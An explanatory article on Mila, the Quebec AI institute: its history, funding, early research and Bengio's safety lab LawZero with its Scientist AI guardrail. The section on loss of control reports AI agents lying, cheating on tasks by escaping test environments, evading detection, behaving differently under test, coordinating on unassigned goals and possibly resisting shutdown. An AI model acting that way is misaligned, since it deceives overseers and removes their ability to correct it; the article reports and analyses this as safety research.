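# Mila, the Quebec AI Institute: its origins, its funding and its work on AI safety

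## What is Mila, and how did it grow out of Bengio's university laboratory?

Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute is a non-profit research institute in Montreal. It is based on a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, and also includes professors from other Quebec universities, who remain employees of those universities. It grew out of a laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its main subject is still deep learning, the technique behind today's language models and image generators. In October 2025 the institute had 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers, according to its 2025 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*. Mila's June 2026 press release, *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, puts the whole community at more than 1,500 people.

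These figures count affiliates rather than employees. Mila uses the term "student researchers" to include postdoctoral fellows, interns and visitors as well as master's and doctoral students. The professors come from the two founding universities, from their close partners Polytechnique Montréal (an engineering school) and HEC Montréal (a business school), and from Université Laval, the Université de Sherbrooke, the École de technologie supérieure and Concordia University. Mila describes itself as the world's largest academic research centre for deep learning. That may well be true, but it depends on counting professors who hold their posts elsewhere. In the body of the 2026 release, Mila claimed only to be one of the largest academic AI centres.

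Deep learning is a way of training neural networks that have many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a program measures the error in the network's output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. The layers in between learn what to detect through this process, whereas older systems relied on features that an engineer had chosen. In a network for photographs, the early layers typically come to respond to edges and the later ones to shapes and whole objects.

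### From LISA to Mila

Bengio founded his laboratory at the Université de Montréal in 1993. It was first called the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs, or LISA, according to Mila's note on the use of its brand. Few researchers were interested in neural networks for much of the next fifteen years, and the tools were rudimentary. Hugo Larochelle, who did his doctorate under Bengio and is now Mila's scientific director, recalled that students in the early 2000s had to build their models from scratch (Hemmadi, 2025, *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*).

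A second group, McGill's Reasoning and Learning Lab, formed across the city in 2001. It worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. Both lines of work continue at Mila, whose *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists deep learning and reinforcement learning as its two main fields.

LISA then became the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, or MILA, in capitals. Mila describes this stage as brief but does not date it. The name was in use by July 2015, when *MILA*, a notice from the Centre de recherches mathématiques, announced that the institute, under Bengio, had become one of the centre's laboratories. The renaming therefore came at least two years before the partnership with McGill. The institute and the centre were running a summer school on deep learning in 2015 and expected almost two hundred participants.

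That partnership dates from 2017, with Polytechnique and HEC Montréal as close collaborators. The same year, the federal government began the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which funds Mila and two sister institutes. Mila also incorporated under its present name that year. "Mila" has no longer been an acronym since then, although the institute still wrote it in capitals in some announcements into 2018.

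Mila's own accounts conflict on when it became a non-profit. In a July 2018 press release, Mila (2018) gave the date as July 2017, but Mila (2021) and the institute's current web page give 2018. The earlier date is more credible because it comes from a document written only a year after the event and agrees with the incorporation in 2017. The later date probably refers to when the new organisation got its permanent leadership. In May 2018, Mila (2018) announced that an interim board had elected twelve volunteer members, six from universities and six from business and finance. In the same announcement, Mila named Bengio scientific director and Valérie Pisano president and chief executive.

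In 2019 the institute moved into new premises in Mile-Ex, a former industrial district of Montreal. Mila's *Annual Report 2018–2019* (2020) put its membership at 450 people, more than 300 of them researchers. The community has more than tripled since, with 42 faculty members joining in the year to October 2025. Two thirds of the students now come from outside Canada.

### The results that made the laboratory's name

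Most of the work for which Mila is best known came out of the university laboratory, often from a handful of people, before the institute took its present form. Mila lists word embeddings, attention and generative adversarial networks among its early contributions.

Word embeddings go back to *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), by Bengio, Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. The standard models of the time counted short sequences of words, so they had little information about sequences that never occurred in the training text. Bengio and his co-authors built a network that assigned each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and learned these lists as it learned to predict. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Training on a sentence about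 a cat walking in a bedroom therefore also raises the probability of one about a dog running in a room, even if the second never appears in the training text. Present-day language models still begin by turning their input into such lists.

Attention came eleven years later, as a solution to a problem in machine translation. Neural translation systems in 2014 used two networks. The first read the source sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector), and the second produced the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translation quality dropped on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio kept a separate vector for every source word. Their first network reads the sentence in both directions, so each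 vector contains information about a word and the words around it.

Before each word of the translation, the system goes through three steps. A small additional network gives every source word a score, based on that word's vector and on the state the translation has reached. The system then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by the formula

weight of word *j* = exp(score of *j*) / (sum of exp(score) over all source words)

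where exp is the exponential function. Lastly, it multiplies each source vector by its weight and adds up the results. This weighted average goes to the second network, which uses it to choose the next word.

Suppose the source is "the black cat" and the French translation so far is "le". The next word should be "chat", so "cat" ought to count most. The calculation below uses invented scores and vectors of only two numbers, where the real system's had many hundreds.

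| Source word | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| black | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| cat | (4, 2) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Total | | | 23.80 | 1.000 |

The first number of the weighted average is 0.042 × 0 + 0.114 × 1 + 0.844 × 4 = 3.49, and the second is 0.042 × 1 + 0.114 × 0 + 0.844 × 2 = 1.73. The result, (3.49, 1.73), is close to the vector for "cat". For the next word, "noir", the network computes new scores. If "black" now gets 3 and "cat" gets 1, their weights swap and the average becomes (1.30, 0.27), much nearer to "black". This lets the system handle the different order of noun and adjective in the two languages. Nobody has to specify which French word corresponds to which English one. Every step is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so ordinary training adjusts the scoring along with everything else.

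Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio tested the method on English-to-French translation using BLEU, which scores a translation higher the more it overlaps with human translations. Trained on sentences of up to fifty words, their system scored 26.75, against 17.82 for a comparable one without attention. The established phrase-based system Moses still did better over the whole test set, at 33.30. But on sentences containing only words in the neural system's vocabulary, a version trained for longer scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63. This was a striking result for a method that was new that year, but attention had larger consequences through the transformer, the "T" in ChatGPT, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The transformer drops the step-by-step networks of 2014 and relies on attention throughout, including attention between the words of a single sentence. In 2025 the 2014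 paper was runner-up for the Test of Time award of the International Conference on Learning Representations, which Mila co-founded.

Generative adversarial networks also date from 2014. Ian Goodfellow, then a doctoral student in Montreal, and seven colleagues described them in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to produce new examples, such as images, that resemble those in a training set. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. Another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate and the generator to make them less accurate. Goodfellow and his colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this contest has a single solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator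 can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. In practice, the networks became notorious for unstable training, but for several years they were the leading method for generating realistic images.

### Professors, students and staff

Mila no longer follows a single professor's interests, as a laboratory run by one professor can, because the people who do most of its research answer to someone else.

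Professors at Mila hold both a university post and an affiliation with the institute. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* gives two examples. AJung Moon is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, runs a laboratory on responsible AI at McGill and is a core academic member of Mila. David Meger is an associate professor of computer science, co-directs McGill's robotics laboratory and is an associate member of Mila. Core members have more duties and privileges at the institute than associate members. The most valuable privilege is probably access to Mila's own computers, which is open to core members' students but not to those of associate members.

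Students are also tied to both Mila and a university. Mila grants no degrees. Each autumn, applicants can request a supervisor through a form on Mila's website, but they must apply separately to the supervisor's university, which decides on admission. Some professors recruit outside the form. Stipends typically come from the supervisor's research funds, and Mila reports average ranges of $20,000 to $27,000 a year for a research master's and $25,000 to $31,000 for a doctorate. The choice of a student's research subject therefore rests largely with the student, the supervisor and whoever funds the supervisor's grants.

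The scientific director heads this arrangement but does not command it. When Larochelle took the post in September 2025, some months after Bengio gave it up, Mila (2025) described the role as chairing the institute's Scientific Council and guiding the strategic direction of its research. Hemmadi reported that the director also decides who may be affiliated, encourages researchers to work together and helps to raise money. HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila Interim Scientific Director* (2025) describes the job similarly for the months between Bengio and Larochelle. Charlin, a professor at HEC, was to organise the research with associate directors, the council, the faculty, the executive team and the board.

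The board and the Scientific Council also share the choice of director. They appointed the seven-member committee that selected Larochelle. The universities are strongly represented on the board. Mila's *Board of Directors* page lists senior figures from McGill, the Université de Montréal and Sherbrooke, along with the chief executive of an insurance company. Academic freedom is one of the institute's stated values, as it already was in 2018–19.

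A director who wants to change what Mila studies therefore has to rely mainly on persuasion and recruitment. Larochelle's first priority, for example, is to have more of what he calls "AI and x" projects, which join deep learning to a field such as ecology or medicine. He has encouraged professors and students to take up such projects and has worked on one himself, developing software that identifies trees from drone footage. Control over who can affiliate with Mila gives a director more influence, but it works slowly. Even at the recent rate of about 40 new faculty members a year, newcomers would take several years to outnumber the professors already there, who had more than 650 projects under way in 2025.

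Mila can assign the work of its own staff, however, because it employs them. They include engineers who build AI systems with companies, advisers on responsible AI and a governance team. The governance team worked with the Montreal research consortium IVADO to write a guide to AI for Quebec's higher education ministry. In 2025 Mila added three studios, which are teams of engineers and designers who turn projects into usable products. One studio has been developing an assistant called Allia, which helps families of autistic children fill in applications for financial aid. The other two work on climate and on AI safety.

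## Who pays for Mila, and what do they expect in return?

The federal and Quebec governments, companies and a small number of donors fund Mila. Its accounts for 2024–25 show revenue of C$57.2 million, including government grants, industry contracts and rent, and expenses of C$54.7 million. The accounts leave out C$2.6 million spent on LawZero, the safety laboratory that Bengio launched in 2025. These totals understate the cost of research at Mila, because the professors' salaries and much of the students' support come from elsewhere.

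Mila disclosed contributions from public bodies in a July 2025 filing with the federal government. The IJF, a Canadian investigative journalism organisation, lists C$7.9 million from the research organisation CIFAR, C$5.9 million from the federal industry department (ISED) and C$7.2 million from Quebec's economy ministry. Small sums from the National Research Council and the city of Montreal brought the total to C$21.2 million. CIFAR distributes federal money for AI, though it is not a government department. If its contribution is counted as federal, Ottawa supplied about 65% of the total and Quebec 34%.

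Bengio once gave members of Parliament roughly the opposite proportions, testifying that Quebec had provided two thirds of the investment in Mila and Ottawa one third (openparliament.ca). Quebec's contribution has probably shrunk since then, judging by the grants below.

| Start or announcement | Funder | Amount for Mila | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Quebec | Up to C$80 million over five years | Part of the province's AI strategy |
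| February 2022 | ISED | C$20 million, later raised to C$28 million | Helping organisations to develop, adopt and commercialise AI |
| April 2025 | ISED | C$19.7 million over four years | A computing cluster for AI research |
| February 2026 | Quebec | C$36 million | University research, talent and business adoption |

### The federal strategy

The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy began in 2017 with C$125 million for the whole country. CIFAR received this money to set up research chairs and three national institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto (CIFAR, 2022). In return, the institutes were to hire more scientists, do more research and train more students (Smith, 2017).

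If the two-to-one ratio in Bengio's testimony held for the five years from 2018, and Quebec paid the full C$80 million, Mila received about C$40 million of the C$125 million in federal funding. That is close to a third, which is plausible for one of three institutes.

The second phase, announced in June 2022, was worth C$443 million. Of this, the Government of Canada (2022) set aside C$60 million for the three institutes together. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists C$208 million over ten years for CIFAR and C$40 million for computing. Industry clusters and the Standards Council of Canada also received funding.

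ISED pays the institutes through contribution agreements, according to its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0*. The recipient does not repay the money but agrees to pursue certain results. According to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register, Mila's agreement was originally worth C$20 million, a third of the C$60 million. By March 2025 the government had raised it to C$28 million and extended it to March 2027.

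The agreement pays Mila to help businesses, health providers and non-profits produce innovations, train their employees and use or sell AI, rather than to do research in general. In its last reported financial year, Mila counted 382 adoption projects and other engagements, involving 227 organisations. The National Research Council also supported advice to more than 40 smaller companies. One of them, Densitas in Halifax, worked with Mila on software for breast cancer screening.

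A separate federal contribution of C$19.7 million, also listed in the Government of Canada's register, is for a computing cluster open to researchers and industry. The contribution runs until March 2029.

In January 2026, as the government prepared a new strategy, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* that the three institutes and CIFAR had asked for C$434 million to recruit and keep leading researchers and to continue their work on commercialisation. The government published the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June. McLauchlan (2026) listed three commitments that concern the institutes in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*: about 70 more chair appointments, C$130 million to commercialise AI research and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal government's own safety body.

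These are again national figures, and the government did not specify a share for Mila when it announced them. Part of the C$130 million will support "founders-in-residence", who build companies on research ideas. The C$50 million is for CAISI, so Mila's researchers can benefit only indirectly, for example through the safety research programme that CIFAR runs for CAISI.

### How a Canada CIFAR AI Chair works

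A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a funded research post held by a professor at a Canadian university. One of the three institutes nominates the researcher, and CIFAR appoints them after a review by outside scientists. The funding supports the professor's research programme, including the students and postdoctoral fellows who work on it. It also helps universities compete for people who could work abroad or in industry. A term normally lasts five years and is renewable.

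The programme's first purpose was to recruit researchers. By 2022 it had brought in more than 100, about half of them from other countries, according to CIFAR. The total has since passed 125, according to CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. At Mila, the programme had recently become mainly a way to keep people. In the year to October 2025, 14 professors there had their chairs renewed and only one received a new chair. Another 70 appointments across the country would therefore substantially expand the programme.

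Chairs give the government little control over what their holders study. Moon holds one for work on responsible AI, and Meger holds one for work on robotics. The chairs strengthen Mila's community but don't give its management a budget to direct.

### Quebec's money

Quebec's pledge of up to C$80 million from 2018 would have come to as much as C$16 million a year, more than twice the C$7.2 million in the 2025 disclosure. The province made its next large announcement on 27 February 2026, when the economy minister, Jean Boulet, and two colleagues presented a C$36 million grant at Mila. The money comes from a five-year, C$7.5 billion innovation strategy, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*.

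The ministers justified the grant mostly on economic grounds. Boulet called university research and a skilled AI workforce essential to creating wealth and staying competitive (Mila, 2026). His parliamentary assistant, Céline Haytayan, expected the whole Quebec economy to gain in the long term, and Chantal Rouleau, the minister responsible for Montreal, spoke of attracting more talent to the city. The announcement also named aerospace, life sciences, quantum technology, and security and defence as industries that should benefit. Boulet said that AI should develop in an "ethical and responsible manner", but none of the three mentioned preventing serious harm from advanced systems.

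### The open-source task and Mozilla

The federal strategy, "AI for All", had made open-source AI a national priority, meaning models that anyone can typically download, modify and use for free. In September 2026 Mila also took on this part of the strategy and was negotiating money for it, according to *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (McLauchlan, 2026). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, would say only that the sum was "in the tens of millions", and no final figure had become public by early December. Even at the low end of that range, the sum would be comparable to Mila's whole C$28 million adoption agreement.

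The work builds on a partnership with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The two organisations began working together in March 2026 on a project that included private memory for AI agents, according to Mozilla's announcement. In September they began work on a ready-to-use package that lets an organisation run AI on its own machines. Mozilla contributed an initial C$5 million, and Hypertec, a Montreal computing company, promised C$1 million for the first year. Mila leads the technical work.

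The package has two parts. One is an open standard for how the components of an AI system exchange information, so that a user can replace one component, such as the model, without rebuilding the rest. The other is a working version of the whole system, with controls over who may see which data. A small manufacturer could use it to search its manuals and old project files, draft reports and help its programmers, without sending company information to an outside provider or paying one for every request.

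Mozilla argues that the project is needed because good open models already exist but are hard to put to work. In its own research, 79% of developers adding AI features used open models, but only 53% of teams ran them in production. Mila and Mozilla expect to publish working technical standards within six months of the September announcement, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses*.

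### Companies and the venture fund

Unlike most of Mila's industrial partners, Mozilla is paying for something that anyone will be able to use. In 2025 Mila had 176 partner organisations, 49 of them new that year, and more than 100 of its students did internships in industry.

Google was an early corporate funder. It gave US$4.5 million in 2016 and another C$3.9 million over three years from 2020, according to *Google Canada Invests CA$ 3.9 Million in Montréal-Based AI Institute, Mila*, by the law firm Goodmans. Mila also has a personal tie to Google through Larochelle, who led the company's AI laboratory in Montreal before he became Mila's scientific director.

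Some recent agreements give Mila access to technology. In September 2025 Mila, Hypertec and the data-centre company 5C announced a C$250 million "Sovereign AI Research Hub" and a new campus in LaSalle, in the south-west of Montreal. Mila is to contribute expertise, and researchers and startups are to get secure access to advanced computers. The C$250 million is the value of the project, and Mila has not presented it as a grant to the institute.

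In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, agreed to give Mila's researchers access to them. Mila (2026) said this would benefit work on responsible AI, health, sustainability, robotics and systems of several interacting agents. The two organisations also plan to build assistants that help scientists find and assess promising results. Startups in Mila's venture programme get access too. In return, Anthropic gains contact with Mila's researchers, opportunities to exchange knowledge and a place in Montreal's AI community. The announcement gave no monetary value for any of this. The arrangement is useful for safety research, since outside researchers need access to leading models to study them closely, but it also makes Mila's researchers partly dependent on a company whose products they may want to criticise.

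The largest private sum connected with Mila is the US$100 million that the Venture Scientist Fund aims to raise. Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched the fund in January 2026 to invest in more than 55 companies coming out of Canadian AI research. According to Mila (2026), the fund is open to researchers around all three national institutes and can become involved before a company formally exists. Any money it raises will go into these companies, so it is not income for Mila.

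Mila's case for the fund is that Canada has about 10% of the world's top AI researchers but attracts less than 2% of global venture investment in AI. *Mila and Inovia Capital announce $100M fund to boost Canadian AI* (Patriquin and Hemmadi, 2026) cites a report by Mila and the consultancy Bain & Company, which found that nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups have their headquarters in other countries. In Montreal, for example, the Californian company ServiceNow bought Element AI four years after Bengio helped to found it in 2016.

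It is unclear how much the fund has raised. Stéphane Marceau, who runs Mila's venture activities, would not tell Patriquin and Hemmadi how much of the US$100 million was secure, or whether the federal government would invest. In July 2025 the institutes had asked Solomon for a C$75 million federal fund for companies led by scientists, arguing that such companies struggle to raise money in their early stages.

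### Donations for safety

Philanthropists have paid for safety work at Mila more directly than governments have. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended US$2.4 million over four years for technical research on the risks of advanced AI by Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and by Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Bengio did not make this kind of research his main concern until 2023. In 2024–25 donors gave nearly C$2 million more for his international work on AI safety and public policy.

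That last sum equals about 3% of Mila's revenue for the year. The other funders have mostly asked for something else. CIFAR's chairs and much of Quebec's support are meant to attract and train talent, and ISED's C$28 million to spread the use of AI. The venture fund and the C$130 million in "AI for All" are for new companies. Responsible development is one of the general aims of the programme behind ISED's agreement, but the results expected of Mila all concern innovation, skills, adoption and economic or social benefits.

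The small amount of money earmarked for safety is a poor measure of how much safety research Mila does, because professors can also spend chair funding or ordinary research grants on it.

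## Why did Bengio turn to AI safety, and what did he build next?

Until 2023 Bengio treated the dangers of advanced AI as a distant problem, although he knew the arguments and his own group had received part of a 2017 Open Philanthropy grant for research on such risks. He explained this attitude in October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in the online publication Transformer. He wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and that he had told himself others would find solutions in time. He called this "motivated reasoning", which means believing something because one wants or needs it to be true.

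Bengio turned to AI safety because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He was trying it out in early 2023, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). He concluded that the field was much closer than he had assumed to building powerful systems that nobody knew how to control. That spring he was the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The companies carried on, and in spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero.

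Bengio wrote the 2026 letter to persuade employees of the leading AI companies to resign. His confession suits that purpose, because he was asking them to examine their own reasons for staying. His account fits what he did at the time. It explains why he once dismissed the warnings, but whether they were right depends on the arguments for them.

### From capable agents to loss of control

AI agents are systems that plan and act for themselves to complete a task. Leading companies are trying to build agents that can do almost anything a person can. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that such agents would be useful, but they worry that current training methods give agents goals that nobody chose.

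In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traced these goals to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, most of it by people pursuing their own goals, including survival and influence. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters like. Developers do not specify the goals that result. For example, a model rewarded for approval may learn to flatter, because raters often prefer answers that match what they already believe.

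Developers cannot check which goals a model has acquired. Sometimes the goal they set has a loophole, and the model exploits it. In other cases the goal is sound, but the model learns a different one that produces the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. For example, a robot trained to empty bins in offices where every bin is grey may learn to empty grey containers. In a new office, it would skilfully empty the grey storage boxes too. No test in the original offices would reveal the mistake. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

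Staying in operation and controlling more resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a capable agent may resist shutdown even though nobody trained it to survive.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to check its models risks falling behind. In his letter, Bengio rejects the common justifications for racing, which are that the United States must build these systems before China does and, from each company, that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build them safely, and he doubts that adequate regulation will come in time.

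The first steps of this argument have become much harder to dismiss. In the incidents that prompted Bengio's blog post, agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. The argument that such incidents could lead to a permanent loss of human control is weaker. Bengio and colleagues (2025) rely partly on scenarios that nobody has shown to be impossible, which is a low standard of evidence. They do not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when the possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. Several Mila professors reject Bengio's view of the risk.

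### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to give governments a shared summary of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The report covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks, but it does not recommend policies.

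The first full edition came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The second followed in February 2026. Because so many experts and governments take part, the report makes more cautious claims than Bengio, its chair, does. The 2025 edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is, whereas Bengio considers the danger serious enough to reorganise his career around it.

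Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, ran most of the report's secretariat. A few people at Mila supported Bengio as chair, and donations for his international work went through Mila, but Mila did not commission the report or decide its conclusions.

### The change of scientific director

In March 2025 Mila announced that Bengio would step down as scientific director to concentrate on AI safety. Laurent Charlin took over as interim director in April, and Hugo Larochelle became the permanent director in September. Bengio kept his professorship at the Université de Montréal and became a scientific adviser to Mila.

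Larochelle's main priority, his "AI and x" projects, is quite different from Bengio's. A scientific director can impose little on Mila's professors, so Bengio could hardly have turned the institute into a safety laboratory even if he had stayed. A new organisation allowed him to hire people for a single research programme.

### LawZero's ties to Mila

LawZero was incorporated in May 2025, and Bengio launched it on 3 June with more than 15 researchers. The name refers to the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids robots to harm humanity. Later that month, Sam Ramadori, who had run the Montreal company BrainBox AI, became co-president and executive director, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab*. Bengio is the other co-president and the scientific director.

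The research began at Mila. The February 2025 paper had thirteen authors, twelve of whom gave Mila as an affiliation. A follow-up paper in June 2026 had sixteen authors. Ten of them belonged to LawZero, and only three of those ten, including Bengio, still listed Mila.

In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) called Mila its "operating partner" without defining the term. Mila spent C$2.6 million on LawZero in 2024–25. It also housed LawZero, whose staff of about 40 were still working on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in July 2026, according to Patriquin.

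LawZero seems to have taken over its own administration. Its *Team* page lists vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs, and development and operations. Two of them came from Mila, where Justine Gauthier had been responsible for legal affairs and governance and Catherine Saine had handled strategic initiatives for the chief executive. LawZero also has its own board. By late 2026 Mila was probably more a landlord and a source of researchers than the operator of the laboratory, whether or not the formal partnership was still in force.

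### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain events without having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose two main components. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They suggest using the system to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

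The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design more formally, in three stages.

The first stage prepares the data. A language model learns directly from text, so it learns to write what people write. Scientist AI would instead convert most sources into records of who said what. If someone posts online that a vaccine is dangerous, the system would record that this person made the claim on a certain date and treat whether the vaccine is dangerous as a separate question. It could then learn that people lie, flatter and want to survive without learning to do the same. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

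In the second stage, training produces a Predictor, a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is given the evidence. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor assesses them before giving its estimate. Users can inspect these statements to see how the system reached that estimate.

The main difference from reinforcement learning is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. If users act on a forecast and are pleased with the result, their approval does not affect training, so the Predictor has no incentive to make forecasts that please them.

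In the final stage, deployment, ordinary software passes questions to the Predictor and determines what to do with the answers. When the system works as a guardrail, an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that it will cause a specified harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

The estimate takes account of every theory the system considers plausible:

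probability of harm = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of harm if that theory is true)

As a toy example, suppose an agent is tidying a company's database and the threshold is 1%. All the numbers here are invented.

| Proposed action | Estimated probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an old table to backup storage | 0.2% | Allow |
| Delete the old table | 3% | Block |

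The second estimate could come from combining two theories. The system gives a 97% probability to the theory that no program uses the table any more, in which case deleting it does no harm. It gives 3% to the theory that the billing system still needs the table, in which case deleting it is certain to cause harm. The overall probability of harm is 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, or 3%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed the deletion.

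The 2026 version compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from doing nothing. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the risk is 3% with the action and 0.2% without it, the action multiplies the odds by about 15. If the old system is already failing and the risk without the action is 2%, the same action multiplies them by only about 1.5. The guardrail sets its limit on the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds, so it need not block an action just because the situation was already dangerous.

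### What the safety proof covers

A guardrail is useless if the system behind it is deceptive. Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To let a serious harm through, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such Predictors are rare among all possible ones, and training has no reward that favours them.

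Errors can be far more likely to combine into a disaster when they are coordinated. Suppose a disaster requires twenty particular wrong answers, each with a one in ten chance of occurring by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all twenty is one in 10²⁰. If they have a common cause, such as a hidden goal, the chance could be far higher. The real proof is more general, but it also depends on training not pushing the errors in the same dangerous direction.

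The proof concerns only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, so it does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of accurate predictions. It also measures safety against the best estimate the data allow, rather than against what will happen. The 2026 paper specifies what the data-preparation stage must achieve but provides no algorithm for it, which is a large gap because the design relies on separating claims from facts across a vast amount of text.

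### Rare harms and the demand for agents

The hardest practical problem for the guardrail is estimating the probability of rare harms. A 1% threshold may suit a company database, but the threshold for a catastrophe would have to be much lower. Even with a 0.2% chance of harm per action, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions has about an 86% chance of causing harm at least once. For catastrophic risks, there are few or no past cases to check whether an estimate of one in a million is right.

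LawZero's researchers reply that the system would represent its own uncertainty. It would consider several theories, learn how far to trust its estimates and decline to answer when the risk was too high. This would help with known dangers on which the system had too little data, but less with a danger that none of its theories included. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the data would contain enough information to recognise every relevant hazard.

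Another objection is that companies are building agents because customers want work done, and a system that only answers questions can't replace those agents. LawZero says it doesn't have to, because Scientist AI could supervise other companies' agents, and developers could also build a new agent around it, with the goals written into software that people can inspect. Bengio and his colleagues also argue that a system can propose hypotheses and design experiments without being an agent, so much of AI's scientific value would remain.

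The supervised systems would still be agents, however, and their makers would have to accept the cost and delay of checking their actions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system of safeguards and also calls for independent verification and operational controls. That seems right, since even a good risk estimate can't prevent harm if an agent can act without waiting for it.

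A prediction can also influence events even when the Predictor has no goals. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or could not affect anything, and withholding answers that would have harmful effects. This reduces the problem, but the resulting forecasts may be less useful in the real world, where the AI does exist.

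LawZero has so far made its case mainly through theory. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It aims first to build a guardrail for existing models, and Saine told Patriquin that a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come later. Until LawZero tests a guardrail on capable agents, nobody will know whether the guardrail's estimates are accurate enough, or whether it can block harmful actions without stopping too many useful ones.

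### From US$30 million to C$300 million

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Bengio expected this to pay for about 18 months of work, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Be Giant puts the initial sum at $40 million, which is consistent if that figure is in Canadian dollars. By August 2025, a Gates Foundation grant, whose size LawZero did not disclose, had helped bring the total above US$35 million, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

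Donations on this scale would not have paid for the expansion LawZero wanted. Ramadori hoped to increase the staff from about 40 to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300, and the research also needed much more computing power. The federal government signalled its support in February 2026, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. The same month, Canada and Germany named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation in a joint declaration on AI, described in the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

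On 16 September 2026 the two governments committed up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) treats the full amount as secured, but LawZero (2026) wrote "up to", so the final sum could be lower. Bengio's letter mentions more than $200 million, which is consistent with the C$300 million figure if he meant US dollars. He added that LawZero planned to raise billions more.

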